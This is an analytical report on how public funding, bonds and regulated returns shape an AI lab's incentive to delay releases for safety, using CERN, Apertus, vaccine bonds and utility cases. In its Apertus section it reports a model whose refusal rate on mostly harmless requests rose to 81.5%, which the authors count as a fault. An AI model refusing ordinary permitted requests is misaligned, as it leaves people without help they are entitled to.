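Member states expect something in return for their funding. CERN's *Member States' Industrial Returns and Statuses* explains that CERN divides each country's share of supply contracts by its share of the budget, and classes a country that scores below 1 as "poorly balanced". CERN can give members' companies orders even when its projects run years late. An AI lab would find it harder to repay its members with contracts, since it would spend much of its money on chips that few of them make. They might ask for early access to its models instead, and a late release would then matter to them.

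CERN's budget is also small by the standards of frontier AI. Its members' annual contributions would cover little more than a month's rent on the one cluster that Anthropic leases. In 1993, the United States cancelled a rival to CERN's next big project. CERN's *Superconducting Super Collider project cancelled* notes that this left CERN's own planned machine as the only candidate for a new high-energy collider of its type.

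### The Super Collider and the yearly vote

The American rival was the Superconducting Super Collider, an accelerator that the US Department of Energy was building in Texas. Congress paid for it one year at a time. Mervis's *SSC Faces Uphill Battle For Funds* describes its advocates joining the lobbyists who come to Washington each spring, after a year in which Congress had refused any money to prepare for construction.

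In June 1993 the House of Representatives voted 280 to 150 to end the Superconducting Super Collider, according to *House Votes Against SSC and For Space Station* (1993), a bulletin from the American Institute of Physics (AIP). The Senate then voted 57 to 42 to set aside a similar proposal, as Voteview's *103rd Congress > Senate > Vote 296* (1993) records. AIP's *House Vote on Termination of the SSC* (1993) reports that less than three weeks later, on 19 October, the House voted 282 to 143 for termination. Negotiators from both chambers agreed to end the project two days after that. The collider was one-fifth complete and had cost $2 billion. Congress put the $640 million meant for that year's construction towards shutting it down, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Congress Pulls the Plug on Super Collider* (1993).

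Hardly anyone had attacked the collider's science. AIP's *Looking Back* (1993) blames its defeat on an estimated cost that had grown from a little over $4 billion to nearly $11 billion, pressure to cut the deficit, a lack of foreign money and bad bookkeeping. Of the 113 newly elected representatives who voted, 81 opposed the collider, and many of them knew little about it. The space station had survived by a single vote in June. It had many of the same problems, but it supported far more jobs in more places.

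The collider was years from producing any results, so its managers could not have saved it by hurrying an experiment. The case is therefore weak evidence that yearly budgets make laboratories careless. It is better evidence that legislators who cannot judge the work themselves respond to cost, jobs and visible progress. An AI lab can show progress unusually well by releasing a model that voters and their representatives can try. Six months of testing that finds nothing wrong would impress them much less. A director whose budget comes up for a vote in October would have a reason to release in September. In the delay model above, the vote would act like a contract deadline, since waiting would do the lab little harm until that day. NASA, which also depends on yearly budgets, has felt schedule pressure too. The vote could also encourage caution, since a serious accident just before it might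 close the lab.

The need for visible results could affect a lab's research long before it has anything to release. Leicht worries about "fickle electorates" and members that the United States might buy off, and suggests that governments commit most of their resources in a form they cannot take back. But he also wants the lab to build frontier models in the established way, partly because sceptical policymakers and cautious treasuries can see where it leads. He regards new approaches as long shots, including that of LawZero, the non-profit that Yoshua Bengio founded to develop safer kinds of AI. A lab that chose its research this way might pass over a slower but safer design.

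### Rival states and the race model

A lab with secure funding can still have rivals, and the governments that fund it by treaty may want it to finish before another country's lab does.

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, built a simple model of such a race, which contains no investors or lenders at all. It works as follows:

1. Each of n teams has a capability c, which chance sets somewhere between 0 and μ. The larger μ is, the more skill matters compared with cutting corners.
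2. Each team chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. Precautions slow it down, so its speed is c − s, and the fastest team wins.
3. The winner's AI avoids disaster with probability s.
4. A team gets 1 if it wins without a disaster, 1 − e if a rival does, and 0 if there is a disaster. The number e, between 0 and 1, measures enmity, or how much a team minds losing.

Suppose everyone knows everyone's capability and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the runner-up can overtake by cutting its own safety to just under s − Δ, which is then also its expected payoff. If it lets the leader win, its expected payoff is (1 − e)s, where e is the level of enmity. Overtaking is worthwhile when s − Δ > (1 − e)s, which simplifies to s > Δ/e. The leader therefore chooses s = Δ/e, the highest safety that gives the runner-up no reason to overtake, or full safety if Δ/e is 1 or more.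 With a lead of 0.3 and the maximum enmity of 1, the leader accepts a 70% chance of disaster. If enmity falls to 0.5, it accepts a 40% chance.

Extra teams raise the risk because they shrink the likely gap between first and second place, which averages μ/(n + 1). Information raises it too. If no team knows any capability, even its own, all of them choose s = μ/(ne), or full safety if that comes to more than 1. They are more careful because none of them can see a rival just behind. With μ set at 1, the chances of disaster are:

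| Teams | Enmity | No capabilities known | All capabilities known |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% |

A grant changes none of these quantities. Governments can change them by other means. A multinational lab would lower n, the number of teams, if its members would otherwise each have entered the race alone, but it would add a team if they would otherwise have stayed out. When teams know each other's capabilities, a lab in third place makes no difference, because the leader responds only to the runner-up. A public lab that caught up with the leader would make the race more dangerous.

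Later researchers have revised the result about information. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, by Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024), belongs to a line of work, summarised in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023), in which revealing capabilities usually lowers the risk, except in very hostile races that a team can almost certainly win by cutting corners. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) describes a model by Fudenberg and Koh in which two firms find it harder to keep to a moderate pace when they can hide what they have. That favours openness, which a publicly funded lab could probably offer more easily than a company. The result about extra teams has held up better. The 2026 paper also describes a model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues in which splitting an industry into more firms moves its resources towards speed.

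Developers also have more reason to be careful when an accident hurts only those who skipped precautions, as in *To regulate or not* (2019), where they race over many rounds. In the original model, a disaster leaves every team with nothing. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) gives governments a choice between pausing completely and racing with a 15% risk of catastrophe, and argues that self-interest could lead them to a moratorium. Alternatively, a leader with a comfortable advantage could share some technology with a laggard that agrees to drop out, an idea from work by Stafford and Trager that *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* also covers.

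A public lab would almost certainly start behind other labs, and some evidence suggests that this is bad for safety. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found that players who were behind were more likely to choose unsafe development. The players were not governments, but the result is worrying for a lab whose purpose is to catch up.

### What publicly funded models disclose

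Several publicly funded groups already build language models. The best-documented example is Apertus, a family of free models that ETH Zurich and EPFL, two Swiss federal universities, develop with the national supercomputing centre. In *Apertus*, Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025) report testing the first version by hand for risks such as help with weapons and medical disinformation. They found room for improvement but no problem that "would have warranted the delay of the model release", so they evidently considered delay an option.

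The procedure was stricter for the next version. *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) describes a manual review of every candidate model, which included a recommendation from the head of safety and could block the model's release. Because anyone can remove the refusals from an openly published model, the team also tested copies without them. It gave early access to outside evaluators, including the defence ministry's Cyber-Defence Campus and Spiez Lab, a federal laboratory that tested whether the model would help with weapons of mass destruction. The team's own review found no weapons recipes that went beyond what is already on the web.

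The reviewers were less demanding about smaller faults. In Serbian, which they used to test less common languages, the models did not reliably warn users about harmful health advice. The team released the models anyway, partly because they did better than other common open models. A lab that judges its models by this comparison can be only as careful as its field. Xu and colleagues also list one planned test, a benchmark on companionship between people and AI, as "not completed in time". The team released the models without it, even though nobody had paid for delivery by a certain day.

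Computing time created another deadline. Training of the larger model stopped early because the next Apertus project needed the processors, which left the model less able to understand images and sound. The early stop affected performance, but a lab that wanted another month of safety tests after its computing allocation ran out would have the same problem.

Having no paying customers may have made the team more cautious in one respect. During later training, the smaller model's refusal rate rose from 3.6% to 81.5% on requests that look harmful but mostly are not. Xu and colleagues count this as a fault, although some of the refusals were justified. A company would have struggled to sell such a model.

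Public funding does not seem to determine how well models resist misuse. Hernández-Cano and colleagues measured how often harmful requests succeeded against open models. Among European models built with public support, the success rate was 6% for the smaller EuroLLM, 14.5% for Salamandra and 45.3% for Teuken. For open models from Google, Meta and Alibaba, it ranged from 10.6% to 49.4%. The rates were 35.2% and 31.9% for Apertus, and 26.5% and 29.1% for its successors.

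These scores do not show how the European developers chose their release dates or whether their grants depended on milestones. The Apertus 1.5 team thanks the supercomputing centre for a grant but does not mention any milestones.

All these models are well behind the frontier. Tan, Vincent and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, say that Europe spread its public computing over so many national projects that none had enough for a frontier model. Xu and colleagues write that the main defence against misuse of Apertus is its limited ability, and they left out tests for biological weapons that they consider important for frontier models. The Apertus team has therefore never had to decide whether to hold back a model that was both valuable and dangerous, which is the decision that matters most here. Tan, Vincent and colleagues also warn that underfunded organisations cannot reliably sustain safety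 work. A lab that is free to delay a release may therefore still lack the money to do safety work in the meantime.

### The scrutiny that grants remove

Lenders and buyers put pressure on a lab, but they also check its work. Someone who lends a billion dollars wants to see the accounts, and someone who buys a model will usually test it first. AIP reports that the collider's managers had spent about $2 billion without an accounting system that could track the money accurately. A bank would probably have insisted on one much earlier. Congress's auditors did expose the problem, but by then the project had lost many of its supporters. A treaty-funded lab avoids even the yearly funding review, and if its members always cover its costs, it may come to expect this, which is another case of the soft budget constraint.

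Apertus provides a small example of what users can add to a lab's own tests. A month before version 1.5 was released, about 50 engineers and experts from 15 organisations tried the models. One of the firms, OnPrem.ai, found that a faulty setting let the larger model invent the result of a tool, such as a search or a calculation, instead of waiting for it. The team's own tests had missed this. OnPrem.ai needed only early access and a wish to use the model to find the fault, so a grant-funded lab can arrange the same kind of check without lenders or paying customers.

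Lenders and buyers would have less reason to look for dangers to other people. The Apertus team turned to government laboratories, which had no financial stake in the release, to look for those dangers.

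## Bonds: how they work and who repays them

A lab that needs more money than grants can provide could sell bonds. Bond investors get no vote on when the lab releases a model, but they expect payments on a fixed schedule. The pressure this puts on the lab depends mainly on whose money funds the payments.

### Three kinds of bond

With a state-guaranteed bond, taxpayers repay investors if the borrower cannot, so investors will lend at close to the government's own interest rate. Investors in a revenue bond are repaid only from the income of the project it funded, such as bridge tolls or data centre fees. A pledge-backed bond is repaid from contributions that donors or governments have promised for future years, so repayment does not depend on the borrower's sales.

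The payment trigger is the same for all three bonds. The lab gets its money when investors buy the bonds, which may be years before it has a model to release. The answers to the other three questions above differ from bond to bond.

| | State-guaranteed bond | Revenue bond | Pledge-backed bond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who bears the cost of delay? | The lab until its cash runs out, then taxpayers | The lab until its cash runs out, then the investors | Mostly the donors, who pay on the same dates and get the benefit later |
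| Who judges safety? | The lab, unless the treasury asks for a say | The lab; investors check mainly that the project will earn money | The lab, unless donors make outside review a condition |
| What follows if a payment fails? | The treasury pays, and probably demands changes | Investors agree new terms or take over the project's assets | The donors have broken a promise, but the lab has not |

A revenue bond comes closest to ordinary commercial funding. If a lab sold one to pay for a particular model, a long safety delay would threaten the model's revenue, which is the only income the bondholders could claim.

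### When debt makes waiting more expensive

A fixed debt does not by itself raise the cost of delay. Suppose two labs each expect to earn $100 million a month from a new model, and one of them owes bondholders $60 million a month. If both postpone the release by six months, each loses $600 million. The indebted lab also pays $360 million in debt service, but it would have paid that anyway. Interest on the $24 billion debt mentioned with the delay model is likewise due whether or not the lab delays, so it affects how much cash the lab must find during a delay but doesn't add to the delay's cost.

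The debt starts to matter when the lab can't find the cash to make a payment. It then has to default, ask its creditors for new terms or borrow again, and a new lender who can see that the lab is desperate will charge more. Until the money runs out, waiting costs the lab no more than the lost sales. After that the cost jumps, as it does at the contract deadline in the delay model.

How soon the money runs out depends heavily on the length of the loan. If a lab borrows P at an interest rate r and repays it in equal yearly instalments over n years, each instalment is

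P × r / (1 − (1 + r)^−n)

For a loan of $10 billion at 5%, and a lab with no revenue and $0.5 billion in reserve, this gives:

| Length of loan | Yearly payment | Total interest | How long the reserve lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 years | $0.71 billion | $7.7 billion | 8.5 months |
| 4 years | $2.82 billion | $1.3 billion | 2.1 months |
| 3 years | $3.67 billion | $1.0 billion | 1.6 months |

With the 25-year loan, the lab could spend six months on extra tests and still pay its bondholders, but with the three-year loan it would run out of money before the end of the second month. In practice it would run out sooner in both cases, because it also has to pay for staff and electricity.

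The short loans are the realistic ones for chips, because few lenders would accept a 25-year claim on equipment that lasts about four years. They might if a government guaranteed the debt, but after four years the lab would still owe $9.1 billion on chips that it needed to replace. If it bought each new set with another $10 billion, 25-year bond, by the thirteenth year it would be paying for four sets at once, three of them already scrapped. Its payments would then total $2.84 billion a year, slightly more than if it had repaid each loan within the life of the chips. Long bonds for chips therefore give a lab room to delay in its first decade but not later. They make more sense for land, buildings and power connections.

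### What theories of debt predict about safety

Economists have described several ways that debt changes a borrower's behavior. Most of this work is about private companies, so applying each theory to a public lab requires working out who corresponds to the owner.

Jensen and Meckling (1976), in *Theory of the Firm*, considered an owner who borrows and then chooses between a safer project and a riskier one. The owner keeps whatever is left after repaying the lenders but can lose no more than the company is worth. That makes the riskier project attractive even if it is worth less overall, which economists call risk shifting. Take a lab that owes $5 billion and has a model ready:

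- If it tests the model first, the lab will certainly be worth $7 billion. The owners keep $2 billion after paying the debt.
- If it releases the model at once, there is a 75% chance that the lab will be worth $8 billion and a 25% chance that an accident leaves it worth nothing. The owners keep $3 billion in the good case and nothing in the bad one, or $2.25 billion on average.

Testing is worth $1 billion more overall than skipping the tests, and owners without debt would choose it. With the debt, the owners gain $0.25 billion on average by skipping the tests, while the lenders lose $1.25 billion. Jensen and Meckling add that lenders expect this, so they charge more or restrict what the borrower may do.

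A state guarantee changes the result. A government that owns the lab and guarantees its debts would have to pay $5 billion after an accident, so it would average only $1 billion from the early release, against $2 billion from testing. On these numbers, it should prefer testing. The people running the lab might still prefer the early release, because the loss would come out of the treasury's budget rather than theirs. A director who expects to be dismissed if the lab defaults also has little to lose from a gamble that might prevent a default.

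In *Determinants of Corporate Borrowing*, Myers (1977) described a problem now known as debt overhang. A company with heavy debts may turn down a worthwhile investment because the benefit would go to its lenders. Suppose the same lab is equally likely to end up worth $4 billion or $8 billion, and a safety programme costing $0.3 billion would raise the lower figure to $4.8 billion. The programme would add $0.4 billion on average, more than it costs. But in the bad case the lab still could not repay its $5 billion debt, so the lenders would receive the whole gain. The owners would not fund the programme, and neither would a ministry that had not guaranteed the debt. Overhang also discourages spending on new training runs, so it could slow a lab's progress as well as its safety work.

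Debt can also make managers more careful. Jensen (1986), in *Agency Costs of Free Cash Flow*, argued that managers with more cash than good projects tend to spend it on making the company bigger, and that debt prevents this by committing the cash to lenders. For a lab, this might mean fewer unnecessary data centres and better accounts, but also less of any safety research that looks financially unnecessary. Jensen expected the discipline to matter most in companies with plenty of cash and little room to grow, and much less in fast-growing companies that need more cash than they have. A young AI lab is the second kind of company, so this is a weak argument for funding it with debt.

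The Hungarian economist János Kornai developed the idea of the soft budget constraint, notably in *Economics of Shortage* (1980), from the behaviour of state enterprises under socialism, which could count on subsidies, tax relief or easy credit. A soft budget constraint can both help and harm safety. A lab that expects a rescue can accept a long delay because it does not fear running out of money. But it also has less reason to worry about the cost of an accident, and it may build more than it can safely manage. The rescue may also come with demands, because a minister who has just paid a lab's debts will want visible results.

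| Theory | When it matters most | Likely effect on safety |
|---|---|---|
| Risk shifting | The lab is near default and its owners can walk away | Less testing before release |
| Debt overhang | Existing lenders would gain from new spending | Less safety work, but fewer new models too |
| Debt as discipline | The lab has more cash than good uses for it | Less waste, possibly including useful safety research |
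| Soft budget constraint | The lab expects the state to pay | More room to delay, less fear of costly accidents |

These effects can occur together. A lab might generally expect a rescue and still gamble in a particular year because nobody has promised it one. The theories do not show which effect is largest, so the record of older industries with heavy debts is a useful check.

### The vaccine bonds

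The best example of a pledge-backed bond comes from global health. The International Finance Facility for Immunisation (IFFIm), a charity registered in the UK, has sold bonds since 2006 to pay for vaccinations in poorer countries. It has no employees; the World Bank manages its money. The system works as follows:

1. Governments sign legally binding pledges to pay fixed sums over many years.
2. IFFIm sells bonds to investors on the strength of those pledges.
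3. It passes the money to Gavi, the Vaccine Alliance, which buys vaccines and supports health services.
4. As the governments' payments arrive, IFFIm uses them to pay interest and principal to the investors.

Eleven governments have pledged about $9.7 billion and will finish paying it in 2037 (IFFIm, 2026). By April 2026 the bonds had raised $11.3 billion, but Gavi had received only about $6.6 billion, or 17% of its overall funding (Gavi, *IFFIm Board Chair Report*, 2026). The gap exists mainly because IFFIm's bonds fall due within a few years while the pledges run for much longer, so IFFIm keeps selling new bonds to repay old ones.

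In 2025, IFFIm received $516 million from governments and $655 million from new bonds, according to its *Annual Report of the Trustees and Financial Statements*. It spent $869 million repaying old bonds and $89 million on interest, and gave Gavi $440 million. It covered the difference mostly from investments and financial contracts that protect it against changes in interest and exchange rates.

IFFIm borrows cheaply, having paid an average of 0.36 percentage points above the standard rate for overnight dollar loans over its lifetime. The governments behind it would have paid 0.26 points above that rate, so borrowing through IFFIm costs an extra $1 million a year for each $1 billion borrowed. In April 2026 IFFIm sold a five-year, $1 billion bond at 4% interest, 0.158 points more than the US government was paying, and investors tried to buy almost four times as much as it offered.

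Investors accept such low rates because they are in effect lending to governments. IFFIm also borrows less than its pledges are worth, partly because governments may reduce their payments if countries that Gavi supports fall far behind on their debts to the International Monetary Fund. None had done so as of March 2026. At the end of 2025, IFFIm was allowed to borrow against 76.2% of the present value of its pledges and had used 60.3%. It also keeps a reserve of at least a year's debt service.

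Governments repay IFFIm's bonds, and the amount they owe does not depend on vaccine sales. Manufacturers receive part of the money but do not repay it. IFFIm has given $316 million towards late-stage vaccine research, and if every vaccine in that programme had failed, governments would have owed the same amounts on the same dates. The bonds also did not require the money to be spent by a deadline. When COVAX, the international scheme for sharing Covid vaccines, closed with $480 million of IFFIm's money unspent, the governments agreed to let Gavi use it for other programmes.

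This is about as close as borrowing comes to a patient grant, and a public AI lab could use the same design. A separate body would borrow against governments' pledges and pass the money to the lab. Because the lab would owe investors nothing, it could postpone a model without putting repayments at risk.

However, IFFIm is allowed to defer its payments to Gavi if it needs the cash for other obligations, so a shortage of money would affect the vaccination programmes before the investors. A lab whose funding was deferred would still have to pay for its chips and staff. Leicht's project would also need far more money, about $500 billion in four years, whereas IFFIm has raised $11.3 billion in twenty. Investors might well lend more, but only if governments pledged more.

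The bigger problem comes after the borrowed money is spent. Pledge-backed bonds bring future contributions forward, so governments then spend years paying for things the programme has already bought. Gavi expects IFFIm to contribute $1.34 billion between 2026 and 2030, down from $3.3 billion in the previous five years, although the earlier figure included nearly $1 billion for the pandemic. GlobalCapital's *IFFIm begins review of its future as Lay hands reins to Baker* (January 2026) reported that the programme needed new pledges. An AI lab would need new pledges sooner, because its chips would wear out while governments were still paying for them. Its director might then want an impressive new model to show those governments, as a director with a yearly budget would, though perhaps only every four or five years.

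Governments could also undermine the design by attaching the wrong conditions. *Financing the AI Triad* (Velasco, Adan and colleagues, 2026) draws lessons for financing AI in poorer countries from nine international funds, including Gavi. It recommends making money available early and keeping a twelve-month reserve, much as IFFIm does. But it also recommends that funders provide a first round of money, usually for twelve months, and release more according to results. That is sensible for a national data centre, because the funder can see whether it works. But if a frontier lab's results were measured by new models, the pledges would become payments on delivery, and the lab would again lose money by delaying a model.

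### Letting a regulator set the income

Most public borrowers do not have donors. Utilities often borrow against their customers' bills instead, and lenders trust them because a regulator sets prices high enough to cover the debt. Under the public-utility option in *Airbus for AI*, a national branch of the company would similarly earn a set return on its data centres. Tan and colleagues would let each country decide whether to adopt it.

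The value of the equipment on which a utility earns its return is called the regulated asset base. In their version it would include the computing clusters for training and running models, research facilities and large stores of data. In the usual form of the system, the regulator lets the company collect

running costs + depreciation + (allowed return × asset base)

each year, where depreciation is the part of the equipment's cost that customers repay that year. Tan and colleagues suggest spreading the cost over two or three years, because an AI model stays useful for a much shorter time than a dam or a pipeline. With $10 billion of equipment, three years and a return of 6%, customers would owe $3.9 billion in the first year before any running costs. Over 25 years it would be $1 billion.

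A water company can collect such a charge because its customers can't switch suppliers, but an AI company's customers could switch to a rival's model. Unless the government made people pay, through taxes or a levy, the branch might never collect the income the regulator had allowed, so lenders would probably want a state guarantee as well.

If the branch did receive this income, it could postpone a model without losing its return. But American regulators have traditionally let companies earn a return only on equipment that is "used and useful", so someone would have to decide whether a cluster that spends six months on safety tests qualifies. If it didn't, the branch could earn a return on the cluster by serving customers but not by testing whether a model was safe to release.

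Tan and colleagues propose funding safety audits with a small charge on the branch's gross revenue, so the auditors' budget would grow with sales. A fixed fee would give the auditors less of a financial stake in the release decision.

The regulated asset base has a well-known weakness. *Behavior of the Firm Under Regulatory Constraint* (Averch and Johnson, 1962) showed that a company whose allowed return is higher than its cost of capital will use too much equipment and too little of everything else. If the branch may earn 7% and can borrow at 5%, every extra $1 billion of data centres adds $20 million a year to its profit. Another hundred safety researchers would add no profit, because the regulator at best lets the branch recover their salaries. Economists who looked for this effect in American power companies got mixed results, so it may be modest in practice.

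A lab with a financial reason to build ever larger clusters would probably train larger models on them, and its safety staff would not grow at the same rate. Overbuilding is a different problem from releasing a model too early, and spare computing capacity could even help with testing. Tan and colleagues list both over-investment and under-investment as risks, because investment depends on forecasts that nobody can make reliably. They propose more flexible rules. A simpler remedy would be to set the allowed return very close to the cost of borrowing, but if it fell below that cost, the branch would build too little.

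### Who repays the public debt for AI today

No public frontier lab has sold bonds yet, but some governments already borrow to support AI companies and chip makers. South Korea's National Growth Fund, which began in December 2025, is to provide 150 trillion won (about $113 billion) over five years for AI and other advanced industries. Half comes from government-guaranteed bonds and half from private investors, according to the Financial Services Commission's *National Growth Fund Launched to Propel Reinvigoration of Korean Economy* (2025). The fund plans to put 50 trillion won into infrastructure, 50 trillion into low-interest loans, and the remaining 50 trillion into shares, which it will buy mostly through other funds.

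Several parties protect the bondholders from losses. Companies that borrow from the fund must repay it. An earlier plan, the Commission's *Government Plans to Set Up National Growth Fund Worth KRW150 Trillion* (2025), says that the state-owned Korea Development Bank will contribute enough to cover the interest on the bonds, and that 1 trillion won from the 2026 budget will absorb losses first. If these sources are not enough, taxpayers must pay the rest under the guarantee.

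The fund had given AI-related firms more than 8 trillion won by November 2026 and plans to invest over 10 trillion more in 2027, according to The Korea Herald's *Public Growth Fund to invest over W10tr in key AI-related sectors* (2026). One recipient, Upstage, develops its own language models. *Korea's National Growth Fund Bets KRW 560 Billion on AI Startup Upstage* (Choo, 2026) reports that 100 billion won of the investment came from the part of the fund financed by the guaranteed bonds, 30 billion from the development bank and 430 billion from private investors. The investment bought shares, so Upstage owes no repayments or interest on it. Any pressure to release models quickly is more likely to come from the private investors, who provided over three-quarters of the money and have no guarantee.

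Another recipient does have to repay. In November 2026 the fund agreed to lend 1 trillion won to a company that Hyundai set up to buy about 20,000 AI chips, according to *국민성장펀드, 현대차·대한항공 첨단사업 지원⋯총 4.3조 승인* (도, 2026), an article from the Korean news site iNews24. Private lenders will add 763 billion won. The company will lease the chips to Hyundai, Kia and other members of the group, whose rent will presumably repay the loans. The loans resemble a revenue bond with unusually dependable customers. A delay to one AI product would hardly worry the lenders as long as the car makers kept paying.

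South Korea has also weakened one check on the fund's investments. Financial News (2026) reports that, to attract private money, the authorities will not punish banks and other financial firms over investments and loans linked to the fund unless they acted intentionally or with gross negligence. This gives the firms' managers less reason to examine these deals carefully beforehand, though it is not a full soft budget constraint, because the firms can still lose what they invest.

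Japan's Ministry of Finance issues "Semiconductors and AI Bonds" between the 2025 and 2030 fiscal years to cover spending until other money becomes available. The government planned to spend 1,239 billion yen on AI and chips in fiscal 2026, according to Jiji Press' *Japan Eyes 1.5-Fold Rise in Industry Min. FY 2026 Budget* (2025). The Finance Ministry's debt report, *債務管理リポート 2025* (2025), lists the bonds among Japan's ordinary government bonds, which the government repays mainly from taxes. A company supported by this borrowing therefore does not have to repay the bondholders, however late its products are.

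Japan's bridging bonds assume that the government will find a source of repayment later (Bloomberg, *Japan plans ‘bridging bonds’ to fund investment initiatives*, 2026). For its climate bonds, that source is future income from carbon pricing (Kihara and Kihara, Reuters, 2026). The source for AI bonds is less obvious. If a government chose a levy on AI sales, its finance ministry would have an interest in those sales, which might influence a public lab.

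Private borrowers have less protection. In South Korea, a group led by the investment company Brookfield is spending 12.6 trillion won on AI computing equipment for Naver Cloud, of which 10.7 trillion will be loans. *KB Kookmin Bank to lead $9.45 bil. AI infrastructure financing* (Park, 2026) describes financing that relies on expected long-term income from supplying the computing capacity. The lenders mainly care whether Naver Cloud keeps paying for the machines, and only indirectly about what it does with them.

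Mistral, the French AI company, is a more direct comparison because it builds models itself. According to TechRound, it took on its first debt, about €830 million from seven banks, to buy roughly 13,800 Nvidia chips and build a data centre near Paris that was due to open in the second quarter of 2026. There is no sign of a state guarantee, so Mistral would have to repay the loan from its income or its investors' money. As an illustration, repaying it over three years at 5% interest would cost about €305 million a year. A public lab with the same loan and a state guarantee would owe the same amount, but its banks would not have to worry about repayment if a model were delayed.

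## What debt has done to safety in railways, power and water

Railways, power companies and waterworks have borrowed heavily for more than a century, and official inquiries have examined several of their failures. Four American cases show how borrowing can influence decisions about what to build and when to put it into service. In each case, something other than debt could explain much of what went wrong.

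### Railways paid by the mile

The Pacific Railway Act of 1862 supported two companies building towards each other across the American West, the Central Pacific from California and the Union Pacific from Nebraska. The government lent them its own bonds to sell to investors. They received $16,000 in bonds for each mile of easy ground, $32,000 for the high country between the mountain ranges and $48,000 for the mountains. A company received the bonds once it had finished a stretch of track and government inspectors had accepted it. Brookings' *OpenAI floats federal support for AI infrastructure* (2025) says that the loans ran for 30 years, and that the companies also received land along the route and sold their own bonds, secured on the same assets.

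These terms rewarded the companies for covering more distance. The Central Pacific persuaded the government that the Sierra Nevada began on almost flat land a few miles from Sacramento, which tripled the loan for each mile there. In Utah, the companies prepared parallel routes for well over a hundred miles before they agreed on a meeting point in 1869. The Union Pacific used soft cottonwood for many of its sleepers, crossed rivers on temporary timber bridges and laid some of its track on frozen ground. It then spent years replacing much of this work.

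When Congress investigated in 1873, it concentrated on fraud. Union Pacific insiders also owned Crédit Mobilier, the firm that built the line, and used it to overcharge the railway. They could have profited from shoddy work no matter how the government paid. The railway companies were also racing each other for land and future traffic. American railways often built cheaply and improved their lines once the trains were earning money, which could be a sensible use of scarce capital.

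To the extent that the loans caused the haste, they did so more because they were paid out by the mile than because they had to be repaid. A grant of $48,000 a mile would have had much the same effect, perhaps a stronger one, since nobody would have had to repay it. The government was right to insist on an inspection before it paid, but an inspector could more easily confirm that a bridge had been built than judge how long it would last. A lab paid for each model it delivered would have a similar incentive to hurry, even if an inspector had to accept each model first.

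### Washington's unfinished reactors

The Washington Public Power Supply System, an organisation of public utilities in Washington State, sold revenue bonds between 1977 and 1981 to build two nuclear plants. Eighty-eight local utilities had promised to pay for the plants whether or not they produced electricity. Dingell (1989), chair of a congressional committee, attributed the 1982 halt in construction to cost overruns, growing doubts that the region needed the power, and the organisation's inability to sell more bonds. The state's highest court then ruled that Washington's utilities had lacked the authority to make their promises. In 1983 the Supply System defaulted on $2.25 billion, which the federal securities regulator, the SEC (1988), called the largest default of its kind in history.

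The two plants never opened, so they could not cause an accident. The harm was financial, and the Northwest Power and Conservation Council blames it on faulty forecasts and management blunders as well as huge overruns. Electricity customers will be paying until 2044 for other unfinished plants from the same period. The SEC investigated the default for more than four years and took no enforcement action.

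Investors who believed the utilities' promises had little reason to ask whether anyone needed two more reactors. When they stopped buying bonds, they helped to end the project, for reasons unrelated to safety. If a lab had to sell new bonds every few years, its investors could stop it in a similar way, whether it had been reckless or just slow.

### The Tennessee Valley Authority

The Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA) is a closer parallel to a public AI lab because it is a federal corporation without shareholders. Since 1959 it has paid for its power business from electricity sales and borrowing. It planned a very large nuclear programme. *Triennial Assessment of TVA, FY's 1980-1982* (1983), by Congress's auditors at GAO, found that TVA had raised its prices several times, mainly to finance construction, while its customers were using less electricity.

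TVA's managers put the schedule first. Dumaine (1986) describes a 1979 safety report with a request for more staff to check quality at the Sequoyah nuclear plant. The chief of quality engineering warned, "Don't do anything that would delay fuel loading", and TVA did not complete the inspection. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission licensed the first Sequoyah reactor the following year. By the summer of 1985 TVA had shut down all five of its operating reactors over safety, and none ran again until 1988. The commission's *Safety Evaluation Report on Tennessee Valley Authority* traces the problems to the corporation's central management as well as to its individual plants.

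Most of the harm was to TVA's finances, because no radiation disaster followed. By 1995 it owed $26 billion and had spent $14 billion on nuclear assets that were producing no power. GAO's *Tennessee Valley Authority* (1995) warned that the federal government might have to pay some of the debt.

The debt may not have caused the unfinished inspection. TVA did have a financial reason to hurry, since it owed interest and a new reactor earns nothing until it has fuel. But the chief's warning does not mention money, and the same warning could have come from a debt-free organisation that prided itself on finishing on time. GAO thinks that construction delays, overruns and shutdowns largely caused TVA's financial problems, so the debt was partly a result of bad management. The lenders also had little reason to press TVA. One was the government's own Federal Financing Bank, according to GAO's *TVA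 Nuclear Power* (1986).

Whatever the motive, a public body with no investors to please left a safety check unfinished so that it could start a reactor sooner, even though its regulator could have refused it a licence. GAO also examined five nuclear plants with long records of safety violations and found that the regulator had not closed them. With one exception, the plants stopped running only when an incident made it impossible to continue or when their owners shut them. An approval rule like the one in the delay model would therefore work only if the regulator were willing to use it.

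### Flint's pipeline bonds

Flint, Michigan, bought its water from Detroit until April 2014. The city was so short of money that the state had put an emergency manager in charge. In 2013 Flint joined the Karegnondi Water Authority, a new body that planned to sell bonds to build a pipeline from Lake Huron, and agreed to cover about a third of the debt. The pipeline would take years to finish, and in the meantime the city treated water from the Flint River at its own old plant.

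The bonds made the river a more attractive source of water, because if Flint had kept buying from Detroit, it would have paid for expensive water while also preparing to pay for the pipeline. The city had also reached its usual borrowing limit, and it relied on an order from the state's environmental regulator to exceed it. State prosecutors alleged in 2016 that this order also committed Flint to using its old treatment plant, which was not ready.

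The plant did not add the chemical that stops river water from corroding pipes, and lead dissolved into the drinking water of Flint, a city of about 100,000 people. An outbreak of Legionnaires' disease in the same period killed at least twelve people. Flint went back to Detroit's water in October 2015. News From The States (2026) puts the civil settlement at $626 million.

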